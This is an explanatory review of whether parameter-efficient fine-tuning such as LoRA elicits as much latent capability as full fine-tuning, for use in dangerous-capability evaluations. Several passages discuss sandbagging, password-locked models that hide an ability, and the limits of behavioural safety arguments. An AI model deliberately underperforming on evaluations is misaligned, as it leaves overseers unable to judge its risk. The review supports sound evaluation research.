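# Whether parameter-efficient fine-tuning elicits as much capability as full fine-tuning

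## Full fine-tuning, adapters and what it means to elicit a capability

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights or parameters, most of which are arranged in grids called weight matrices. Developers first set the weights through long training on general text (pretraining). Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from those weights and uses narrower material, such as medical questions or programming problems.

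Most fine-tuning adapts a model to a product, but evaluators use it to test for dangerous abilities, because a fine-tuned model sometimes does things that the original never did when prompted. They can train every weight (full fine-tuning), or train only a small add-on or a small share of the weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning costs much less, and it may be the only kind a company allows outside testers to use. If it also elicits less capability, tests that rely on it will underestimate what the model can do.

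### What training changes

Training adjusts a model in many small steps. At each step, the training software runs the model on some data, scores the result, and calculates which direction each trainable weight should move to improve the score (the gradient). It then moves those weights slightly, and the learning rate sets how far.

In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies example answers, and each correction raises the probability that the model gives to them. Training looks for the weights that maximise

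$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its example answer, and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, which the model predicts from the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning does without example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by an AI company, used a typical version. The model attempted each mathematics problem several times, and an attempt counted as good or bad according to how far its score lay above or below the average of its group.

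To use supervised fine-tuning, an evaluator needs someone who can do the task well enough to write the examples. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise success, but it can improve performance only on tasks the model already sometimes gets right. Thinking Machines point out that if every attempt fails, every score is the same and the model learns nothing.

Either kind of training works with either choice of which weights may move. Under full fine-tuning they all may, so the update contains as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, that meant 175 billion numbers for every task somebody wanted to adapt it to. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this, which has since become the most used parameter-efficient method. They started from a guess about the update: although a weight matrix is large, the change that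 fine-tuning needs to make in it may be simple. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, therefore leaves the matrix alone and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

- $W$ is the original weight matrix, with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. Training never touches it.
- $A$ is a trained matrix with $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns.
- $B$ is a trained matrix with $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns.
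- $r$ is the rank, a whole number that the experimenter picks, usually far smaller than either side of $W$.
- $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction.
- $W'$ is the matrix that the adapted model uses in place of $W$.

The pair $A$ and $B$, trained for each matrix that the experimenter chooses to adapt, make up the adapter.

The adapter receives a list of $d_{in}$ numbers. Multiplying by $A$ reduces the list to $r$ numbers, and multiplying by $B$ expands those into $d_{out}$ numbers, which the model adds to the output of $W$. Everything the adapter contributes therefore passes through a bottleneck $r$ numbers wide. At rank 1, it can respond to only one pattern in the input and add only one pattern to the output, at varying strength. At rank 16, it has sixteen such pairs of patterns. Full fine-tuning has no such bottleneck. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues,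 2026), which writes the two matrices in the opposite order, describes the adapter as a compressor of the gradient, which takes roughly the correction that full fine-tuning would make, compresses it and expands it again. Whether this loses anything useful depends on the task.

Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero at first and the adapted model starts as an exact copy of the original. Dividing by $r$ keeps the size of the correction comparable across ranks. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate hardly changed with rank as a result, though it was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Using the same learning rate for both methods will therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

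### Counting the parameters

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter trains 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries in $A$ and another 65,536 in $B$, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count.

An adapter has $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ parameters per matrix, so its size is proportional to its rank. At rank 256 the same matrix needs about 2.1 million trained parameters (12.5%), and at rank 2,048 the adapter has as many parameters as the matrix itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with roughly 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines count about 3 million trained parameters at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256 with every layer adapted. Saying that a model was "fine-tuned with LoRA" therefore means little without the rank and a list of the adapted matrices, because the number of trained parameters can differ by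 a factor of more than two hundred.

Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when it adapts every weight matrix, trains the bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its output) and raises the adapter's rank $r$ to that of the original matrices. Expressiveness here means the range of final models a method can reach. Two methods that can reach the same models may still arrive at different ones, because training takes a different path when it adjusts a product of two matrices than when it adjusts one matrix directly.

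Other parameter-efficient methods put the trainable numbers elsewhere. A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors that the model processes as if they were extra words of input, while every weight stays frozen. Inserted adapter layers, which are very different from LoRA adapters despite the shared name, are small new layers that the experimenter places between the existing ones and trains alone. The experimenter can also train only a subset of the existing weights, such as the last two layers or the bias terms. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) pick the subset at random in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

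Researchers have published dozens of refinements of LoRA. In over 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues compared 20 of them and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most. It is therefore reasonable to use plain LoRA to represent these variants when studying what a small update can do, though the comparison does not extend to soft prompts or inserted layers. They also found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting, so a poor LoRA result may only reflect a poorly chosen rate.

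### Latent capabilities and elicitation

Some of a model's capabilities never show up in ordinary use. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

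A model can quite easily have a capability that it does not exhibit. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Perez and others in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, though they could give better ones to users who opened the conversation differently. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited previously unseen capabilities from models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

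This vocabulary is deliberately limited to what prompts can do. It leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, so studying fine-tuning requires a slightly broader notion. A latent capability is an ability that a model's weights already support but that ordinary prompting does not show. Elicitation means bringing out such an ability rather than teaching a new one.

The dictionary problem is harder with fine-tuning, because training data can also give a model an ability it lacked. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 20 French words with their English translations, and it then correctly translates 5,000 other French words. The model must have already known those words, since they weren't in the training data. If the evaluator instead trains it on 5,000 word pairs and it can then translate only those words, the training taught it the translations. Most real cases fall somewhere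 in between, and comparing scores before and after training can't show which kind of case it is. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning restores an ability that a developer tried to suppress through safety training, it is not always clear whether the model still had the ability or the fine-tuning taught it again.

How much this distinction matters depends on the risk being evaluated. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. One is to bound what a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or building tools around it. For that purpose, an ability that a short training run could add is nearly as worrying as one already present, since the adversary can do the training. The other is to bound what the model itself might do if an input in deployment triggers behaviour that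 did not appear in testing. Nobody will be fine-tuning the model at that moment, so only the abilities already in its weights matter, and an evaluator who has taught it a new skill will overestimate the risk.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that solves 40 out of 100 problems can solve at least those 40 under the conditions of the test, but its 60 failures are harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have received a poor prompt, lacked a tool it needed, or deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a provider's evaluation measures what that provider's own prompts, software and fine-tuning budget elicited, and that someone with more computing power or a better idea of the model's strengths may elicit more.

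*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, reports a finding by the testing organisation METR that changing the elicitation moved scores much more than changing the model version on certain agentic tasks (those in which a model takes a series of actions). The audit concludes that a claim about a capability amounts to a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't describe how the testers tried to elicit that capability.

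Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that *upper* bounds the performance a model might achieve. This differs from the account above mostly because a measurement alone gives a lower bound, while a decision to release a model needs an upper bound, some assurance that the model is no more dangerous than its measured score indicates. To treat the score as an upper bound, an evaluator has to argue that the training set would have exposed any underperformance, that the training signal penalised it, and that the penalty worked. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal reason why some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. A model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so a safety argument from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates.

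Fine-tuning is attractive because it relies less on that cooperation than prompting does. But it also gives only a lower bound on capability, and the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning can affect how tight that bound is.

### Two questions and two ceilings

Discussion of adapters in capability testing tends to run together two questions: whether an adapter matches full fine-tuning, and whether either of them reaches what the model can do. Researchers often answer with a recovered share, the part of a performance gap that a method closes:

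$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{starting score}}$$

Judging how fully a fine-tuning method elicits a capability requires comparing the model's score with its ceiling. In an invented example, a model scores 30 on a test before any fine-tuning, 66 with an adapter and 70 after full fine-tuning. Its true ceiling, which no real evaluator would know, is 90.

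| Method (invented scores) | Score | Share of the gap to full fine-tuning | Share of the gap to the true ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 66 | 90% | 60% |
| Full fine-tuning | 70 | 100% | 67% |

The adapter raises the starting score by 36 points, which is 90% of the 40-point gain from full fine-tuning but only 60% of the 60-point gap between the starting score and the ceiling. Somebody choosing a training method for a product would care about the 90%. The 60% matters more for judging whether the model is safe to release, and switching to full fine-tuning would raise it by only 7 percentage points.

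Published figures also use different ceilings. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and finds that training a few thousand to tens of thousands of parameters can close 95% of it. That percentage does not account for any capability that full fine-tuning itself failed to bring out. Kane and colleagues, who study unwanted behaviours more than skills, divide the score from a partial update by the score from training every trainable parameter, without subtracting the starting score. On the invented numbers, their measure would give 66/70, or 94%. In their larger models, "every trainable parameter" means every parameter of a LoRA adapter, so the comparison for those models does not include full fine-tuning.

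Redwood Research's essay lists several reasons why full fine-tuning might fall short of what the model could achieve. There may be too few training examples, or they may be the wrong ones, because a model may do better with its own strategies than by imitating people. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like the humans might well have made them worse. Reinforcement learning can find such strategies, but only if the model happens to try them. These obstacles have little to do with how many weights are trained, so they would limit adapters and full fine-tuning alike. Similar scores from the two methods are therefore weak evidence that either has elicited the model's full capability. Researchers usually can't observe that full capability, so to study it directly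 they have to build test models with a hidden ability they put there themselves. Examples include the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, which perform well only when the prompt contains a certain string.

### Who faces the limit

Outside auditors often can't choose the fine-tuning method. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators to sending prompts and reading the outputs, and that evaluators tend to get days with a model when they might want weeks. It classes fine-tuning with the deepest level of access, alongside inspection of the model's internals. An online fine-tuning service could be a compromise, because it lets a customer train a model without seeing its weights. But if the service trains only adapters, the auditor can report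 only the adapter's score. If the company behind the invented model had promised to withhold any model that scores 68 or more, the auditor would report 66 and the company would release the model, although full fine-tuning would have given 70. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative, meaning that the evaluation misses a dangerous capability the model has.

Someone who wants to misuse a model with openly released weights isn't restricted to adapters and can train any weight in the model for as long as their money lasts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated such an adversary for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before the company released its gpt-oss models, they fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the adversary had technical skill, the means to collect training data and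 a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

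## How much a small update can hold, and whether it surfaces or teaches a skill

An auditor who can train only an adapter loses something if the skill needs a bigger change to the weights than an adapter can make. Researchers were measuring how big such changes have to be before LoRA existed. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch but let the weights move in only a limited number of directions, which they picked at random beforehand:

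$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

- $\theta_0$ is the list of all $D$ starting weights, which stays fixed.
- $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Each column is one permitted direction.
- $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers, all zero at first. Training changes only these.
- $\theta$ is the list of weights that the network actually uses.

Every weight can still change, but not independently of the others. If $d$ is 1, training can only move the weights along a single line. Each added direction lets training reach more settings of the weights. Li and colleagues raised $d$ until the network performed 90% as well as one they had trained normally, and called that value of $d$ the intrinsic dimension. It was about 750 for a network of about 200,000 weights learning to recognise handwritten digits.

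Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). By training only 200 numbers, they brought RoBERTa, which has hundreds of millions of weights, to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that it tends to be lower for larger models. Hu and colleagues drew on both papers for the guess behind LoRA.

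Reaching 90% of full fine-tuning's score can be easier than it sounds. In the sentence test, about 68% of the pairs match, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 68%. If full fine-tuning scored 90%, the 90% threshold would be 81%. A model scoring 81% would have closed only 13 of the 22 points between always answering "yes" and full fine-tuning, a recovered share of 59%.

### Training a few parameters chosen at random

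*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* avoids this problem by reporting the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that remains when training can write only a tiny amount of information into the model. It treats elicitation as fine-tuning under this limit, which is set by the number of trainable parameters. The experimenters choose those parameters at random. If a run reaches some score with 100 parameters, then 100 are enough, but a better choice might have needed fewer. The results are therefore upper bounds on the number of parameters a task requires.

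Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. At 32-bit precision, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, the size of 400 characters of plain text. It would be hard to fit a complicated skill into that space, so unless the tasks were very simple, most of what the model needed must have been in its frozen weights.

The other half of the gap takes many more parameters to close, with thousands to tens of thousands needed to reach 95%. The recovered share grows along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. For example, a curve that rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, would give 19% at 10 parameters, 81% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. A small update can still recover the second half of the improvement, but most of it takes about a hundred times as many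 parameters as the first half.

Some of the first half of the gap, which takes few parameters to close, may have little to do with skill. A pretrained model can lose marks by answering in the wrong form, for instance by writing more text when a multiple-choice test expects a single letter. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models learn the format of an answer quickly and from little information, while the capability itself can take much longer. They recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. If a large part of the gap is format, a few dozen parameters could close that part without eliciting any capability an evaluator would worry about.

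The S-shaped pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and it remained when models could use more compute to answer. Recovering 95% of the gap might take 10,000 parameters, and even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 300 times that many. If the pattern carries over to that model and the task under test, a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the reason an adapter fails to elicit a skill.

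### How many bits an adapter can store

Teaching a model a new skill may take more capacity than surfacing one it already has. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured an adapter's capacity by training it to memorise random sequences.

Their method relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, a compression program using that model needs 1 bit to record it. At a probability of one quarter, it needs 2 bits. A whole sequence $x$ takes

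$$\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the sequence. Tan and colleagues built each sequence from 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token like that carries 11 bits, so the sequence carries 704, and no knowledge of language can reduce the number. If an adapted model needs only 204 bits for a sequence from its training data, it must have stored 500 bits about that sequence. They added up the stored bits over all the training sequences and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total levelled off.

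In a control test, the adapter saved less than a quarter of a bit on each of 1,024 random sequences it had never seen, so what it had stored was specific to its training data.

On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter. A rank-16 adapter on every layer stored 3.40, and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. Larger adapters thus store more per parameter as well as more in total. Soft prompts stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

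How much an adapter can store also depends on which layers it is added to. A language model alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. An adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for one on the attention layers, with about 37,000 trained parameters in each case. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, whereas an attention adapter can change it only through averages over earlier positions.

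They also tested two ordinary pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family. A rank-1 adapter on the smaller one, with 550,000 parameters, stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences and 93% in 1,600. With 3,200 sequences it stored only 54%, or 2.22 bits per parameter, which rose to 2.53 bits when it was trained four times as long. The larger model's rank-1 adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter and was still improving when training ended. Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable, slightly conservative estimate of what a rank-1 adapter can store.

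### When a dataset fills an adapter

These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much supervised data an adapter can memorise. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 2.7 million parameters and a rank-64 adapter about 175 million, scaling down from Thinking Machines' count for rank 256.

The estimate also depends on how much information the training data contains. Only the answer tokens count, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict the prompts. For easy arithmetic, the estimate assumes that each answer has 500 tokens and that the model's loss averages 1 bit per answer token on the first pass through the data. At 2 bits per token, half as much data would fill the adapters.

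| | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 2.7 million | 175 million |
| Bits stored per parameter | 2.0–2.5 | 2.0–3.4 |
| Total storage | 5.5–6.8 million bits | 350–595 million bits |
| Answer tokens at 1 bit each | 5.5–6.8 million | 350–595 million |
| Examples with 500-token answers | 11,000–14,000 | 700,000–1.2 million |

The upper figure for rank 64 uses the 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues measured at rank 16 on their small models. Their adapters also needed very long training to reach such figures. After a sixteenth of the steps, the adapters on the small model had stored 14% to 34% less, so an ordinary fine-tuning run would probably store less than the table's figures.

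On these assumptions, a rank-1 adapter has room for 10,000 worked solutions, word for word. An evaluator trying to elicit a dangerous skill will rarely have more expert-written examples than that. A rank-64 adapter has room for hundreds of thousands. Thinking Machines and others have measured a gap between adapters and full fine-tuning on datasets larger than that.

The table probably understates how much data an adapter can learn from, because a model doesn't need to memorise its training data in order to improve. Much of what makes text hard to predict is of no general use, such as which of two equally good phrasings a writer happened to choose. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of the useful part, which they call excess description length:

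$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode answer $i$ when it first appears, before training on it. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits it needs for a new answer after training, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The difference is the information the model learned from the data and can apply to new questions. If the answers were random, the model might memorise them but would get no better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL would be zero. Tan and colleagues filled their adapters with random information of this kind.

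If fine-tuning absorbs only 0.1 bits of useful information per answer token, again an assumed figure, the rank-1 adapter would have room for what it could learn from 55 to 68 million tokens, provided it didn't also memorise phrasing. Real training involves both learning useful information and memorising phrasing, so the practical limit probably lies between the two estimates. These estimates apply to training on example answers, since the scores used in reinforcement learning carry much less information.

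### Measuring whether training elicited or taught

EDL can also distinguish between two training runs that have the same scores before and after. Suppose two models are each fine-tuned on 100 examples, and both go from 3 bits per answer to 1 bit per answer on new questions. The first model drops to 1 bit after ten examples, so its first pass through the data takes 10 × 3 + 90 × 1 = 120 bits and its EDL is 20 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 2 bits, so its first pass takes 200 bits and its EDL is 100 bits. The second model needed five times as much information to make the same improvement.

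The first model's pattern is what one would expect from elicitation. Donoway and colleagues explain how very few examples can be enough. A model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already give all of these answers, one example of the kind the user wants may show it how to answer every later question. Teaching can follow a different pattern. When a skill has many parts and the model needs all of them, early examples help little with new questions, and the information gained per example may rise before it falls.

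*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance.

Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before fine-tuning it on the target task. This cut the target task's information threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The result is better evidence than a correlation across tasks, because only the model's preparation differed.

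They also find that parameter-efficient methods start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when training mostly elicits a skill, and at 1 bit or more when it mostly teaches one. On those figures, eliciting a skill that takes 1,000 bits would require 10,000 to 100,000 trained parameters to keep up with full fine-tuning. Any LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has many times that number. Teaching a skill that takes 100 million bits might require 100 million parameters, or a LoRA adapter of about rank 37.

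The elicitation threshold of a hundredth of a bit per parameter is puzzling because an adapter that can store 2 bits per parameter can't have reached its storage limit there. Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as observations that theory doesn't yet explain, so the figures are more useful for rough planning than for deciding whether a particular ability was latent.

### From a small update to a latent ability

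If a few parameters were enough to produce an ability, it is tempting to conclude that the ability was already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the relationship between the number of trained parameters and performance might offer a way to tell elicitation from teaching. The inference depends on four premises:

1. The update can hold only a small amount of information.
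2. A model without the ability would need more information than that to acquire it.
3. The test requires the ability, so a model could not pass it with memorised answers or a better format alone.
4. The frozen weights supplied the ability itself, and not just useful ingredients for it.

The first premise is much stronger for 100 parameters than for an adapter. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can hold 5.5 million bits, or nearly 700 kilobytes, which is enough for a long textbook in plain text. The adapter is a tiny share of the model, but it has plenty of room for new material.

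The digit recogniser of Li and colleagues is a problem for the second premise. Its network started from random weights, so it had no latent ability to recognise digits, but it reached 90% of normal performance with only 750 trained numbers. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hazan and others that goes further: LoRA adapters on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of training the whole network. Tan and colleagues' own adapters stored slightly more random data on an untrained model than on a pretrained one, once they also trained a single number that scales the model's output. Evidently, a frozen network can support a new ability without having learned anything.

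When training only a few parameters is enough for a task, the model may already have known a great deal or the task may have been simple. Training the same small update on a copy of the model with random weights can separate these explanations. If the copy improves as much, pretraining contributed little, but if it barely improves, the pretrained weights supplied something important.

Even then, the fourth premise may be false. The model that had learned multiplication in symbols needed much less information for its next task, but it had only a related skill beforehand. A pretrained model has a huge number of such skills. A very small update could connect three of them and let the model do something that no prompt could have made it do before. Whether to call this elicitation or teaching is partly a matter of definition, but a model deployed without the update can't use the connection.

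### A skill that took 33 million examples

An experiment on reasoning tests the inference more realistically. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. A problem might state that Alex is a "zorbi" and list many rules about what every zorbi is, what everything of that kind is, and so on. Two chains of rules start from this fact, and only one reaches the conclusion that the model has to prove. To choose the right first step, the model has to follow the chains internally. The number of steps it must search ahead is called the lookahead.

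Huang and colleagues began with problems of lookahead up to 8 and raised the limit by 8 whenever the model got 98% of its most recent 800 training problems right. With this curriculum and full fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about 600 million weights, eventually reached 98% accuracy on problems up to lookahead 256. When it was trained on the full range from the start, the same model stuck at about 45%.

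They then repeated the curriculum up to lookahead 128 with LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, and counted the training steps:

| Lookahead completed | Full fine-tuning | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,250 steps | 8,575 steps | 4,375 steps |
| 64 | 10,700 | 22,175 | 12,600 |
| 96 | 19,550 | 31,000 | 19,475 |
| 128 | 27,575 | 43,125 | 31,200 |

Both adapters finished. The rank-8 adapter took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning but used 0.95 times as much computation, mainly because each LoRA step requires less of it. LoRA doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights, so Huang and colleagues count roughly four operations per weight per token, compared with six for full fine-tuning. Much of the delay came early. The rank-8 adapter needed 2.6 times as many steps as full fine-tuning to complete lookahead 32, but almost exactly the same number to go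 from 64 to 96.

Each condition ran with only one random seed, so another run might give noticeably different ratios. Still, one run is enough to show that a rank-8 adapter can complete the curriculum.

The pretrained weights helped the model learn this ability. When Huang and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-0.6B's weights from a random start on a finer curriculum, the model reached lookahead 35. With the same compute budget, the pretrained model reached 244, and it had passed 35 after using about 1/117 of the compute that the randomly initialized model needed. They found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B, another open model, where copies saved later in pretraining advanced faster. Huang and colleagues suggest that the curriculum builds on capabilities already in the weights.

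But a skill can build on pretraining without having been present before fine-tuning. The rank-8 adapter saw about 33 million training problems before it finished, at 768 per step. A handful would probably have been enough if the model had only needed to be shown what kind of answer to give. The randomly initialised model also reached lookahead 61 with a larger budget, so the training could build at least part of the skill without pretraining. Most plausibly, the adapter taught the model a new skill, and pretraining supplied many of its ingredients.

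The size of the adapter doesn't rule this out. Based on the model's published dimensions, a rank-8 adapter has about 5 million trained parameters, under 1% of the model's total. Those 5 million parameters could store some 10 million bits. A programmer can write a search through chains of rules in a few lines of code. Making a neural network carry out that search takes more information, but it needn't take close to 10 million bits.

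### What success and failure are worth

When a small update succeeds, it proves that an update of that size is enough to produce the ability. This answers much of the question for an evaluator concerned with human adversaries, because they could train the same adapter.

Success is weaker evidence of what the model could do unaided, and its strength depends on how little the training supplied. If training 100 parameters on one example produces good answers to thousands of varied questions, and the same training does nothing for a model with random weights, the ability was almost certainly latent. Success with a rank-8 adapter after 33 million examples is very little evidence that the ability was latent. An evaluator who reports the number of trained parameters should therefore also report the number of examples.

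Failure is weaker evidence than success, because many things besides a missing ability can cause it, such as too little training. If Huang and colleagues had stopped training the rank-8 adapter after 27,575 steps, the number full fine-tuning needed to reach lookahead 128, the adapter would have reached a lookahead between 64 and 96. An evaluator comparing the two methods then would have recorded a substantial gap that more training would have closed.

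A poor setting can have an even larger effect. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Tan and colleagues found that an attention-only adapter stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one learning rate and nothing at a rate three times higher. An MLP adapter of about the same size stored roughly 2.3 bits per parameter at both rates. In their experiment with the untrained model, adding the one number that scales the output raised the adapter's storage from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter. Had they stopped before adding it, they could easily have concluded that adapters need pretrained features to work with.

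An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by trying several learning rates, training for longer and raising the rank. If rank 64 does no better than rank 8, the adapter probably had enough capacity. The problem could still be the training data or the order of the examples, and switching to full fine-tuning wouldn't fix either. Huang and colleagues trained every weight in the model, but without the curriculum it stayed at 45% on problems that the same model could learn to solve.

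## Adapters and full fine-tuning compared on supervised data

To compare adapters with full fine-tuning directly, researchers train two copies of one model on the same examples, one with each method. They then give both copies the same test or measure their validation loss, which is the average negative log probability a model assigns to each token of held-out text, so lower is better. Tan and colleagues measured this loss in bits, but the studies below use nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

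In early comparisons, Hu and colleagues and several later groups reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, while others found that it performed worse. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, point out that much of the favourable evidence came from small models doing classification tasks that are trivial for larger models. They chose programming and mathematics as a harder test.

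### Large gaps in code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B in two ways. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). The adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The tests were HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

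| Training data and length | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions, 4 epochs | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics questions, 4 epochs | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

No adapter matched full fine-tuning on raw text. The rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. In mathematics, the model scored 14.5% before fine-tuning. At 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 adapter had achieved 39% of full fine-tuning's improvement over that score, and the rank-16 adapter only 9%.

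The results were different for instruction tuning. On the mathematics questions, adapters recovered 88% of full fine-tuning's gain at rank 16 and 97% at rank 256. On the programming questions, the rank-256 adapter was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning after four epochs, and full fine-tuning caught up after eight, at 49.7%. But ranks 16 and 64, which most people use, stayed clearly behind in programming. An evaluator who had tried only rank 16 would have reported a score of 36% for a model that could reach 50% after training on the same data.

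Adapters did better still on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mix of 326,000 examples that includes conversations, science and mathematics problems, and code. A rank-16 adapter was as good as full fine-tuning in conversation, according to a GPT-4 judge. In mathematics, its best score was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning, but the rank-256 adapter reached 33.5%.

Twenty billion tokens contain far more information than any of these adapters can store, which would explain the gaps on raw text. Limited storage is a weaker explanation for the gap on programming questions. Based on the model's published dimensions, a rank-64 adapter has about 160 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it could store over four times the information in the 73 million training tokens, assuming one bit per token. It still trailed full fine-tuning by 5 percentage points after four epochs. That difference is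 only about nine HumanEval problems, but higher-rank adapters scored higher at every epoch. An adapter can apparently fall behind well before it reaches its storage capacity, as Donoway and colleagues also found.

### The rank of a full update

To look for an explanation in the weights, Biderman and colleagues subtracted each original matrix from its fully fine-tuned version and used singular value decomposition to break the difference into rank-1 patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. They then counted the patterns needed to account for 90% of the variance in the difference. The count was more than 1,500 for one attention matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Across the model, it was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter after only 250 million tokens, and it grew with further training. The count was higher for MLP matrices than for attention matrices.

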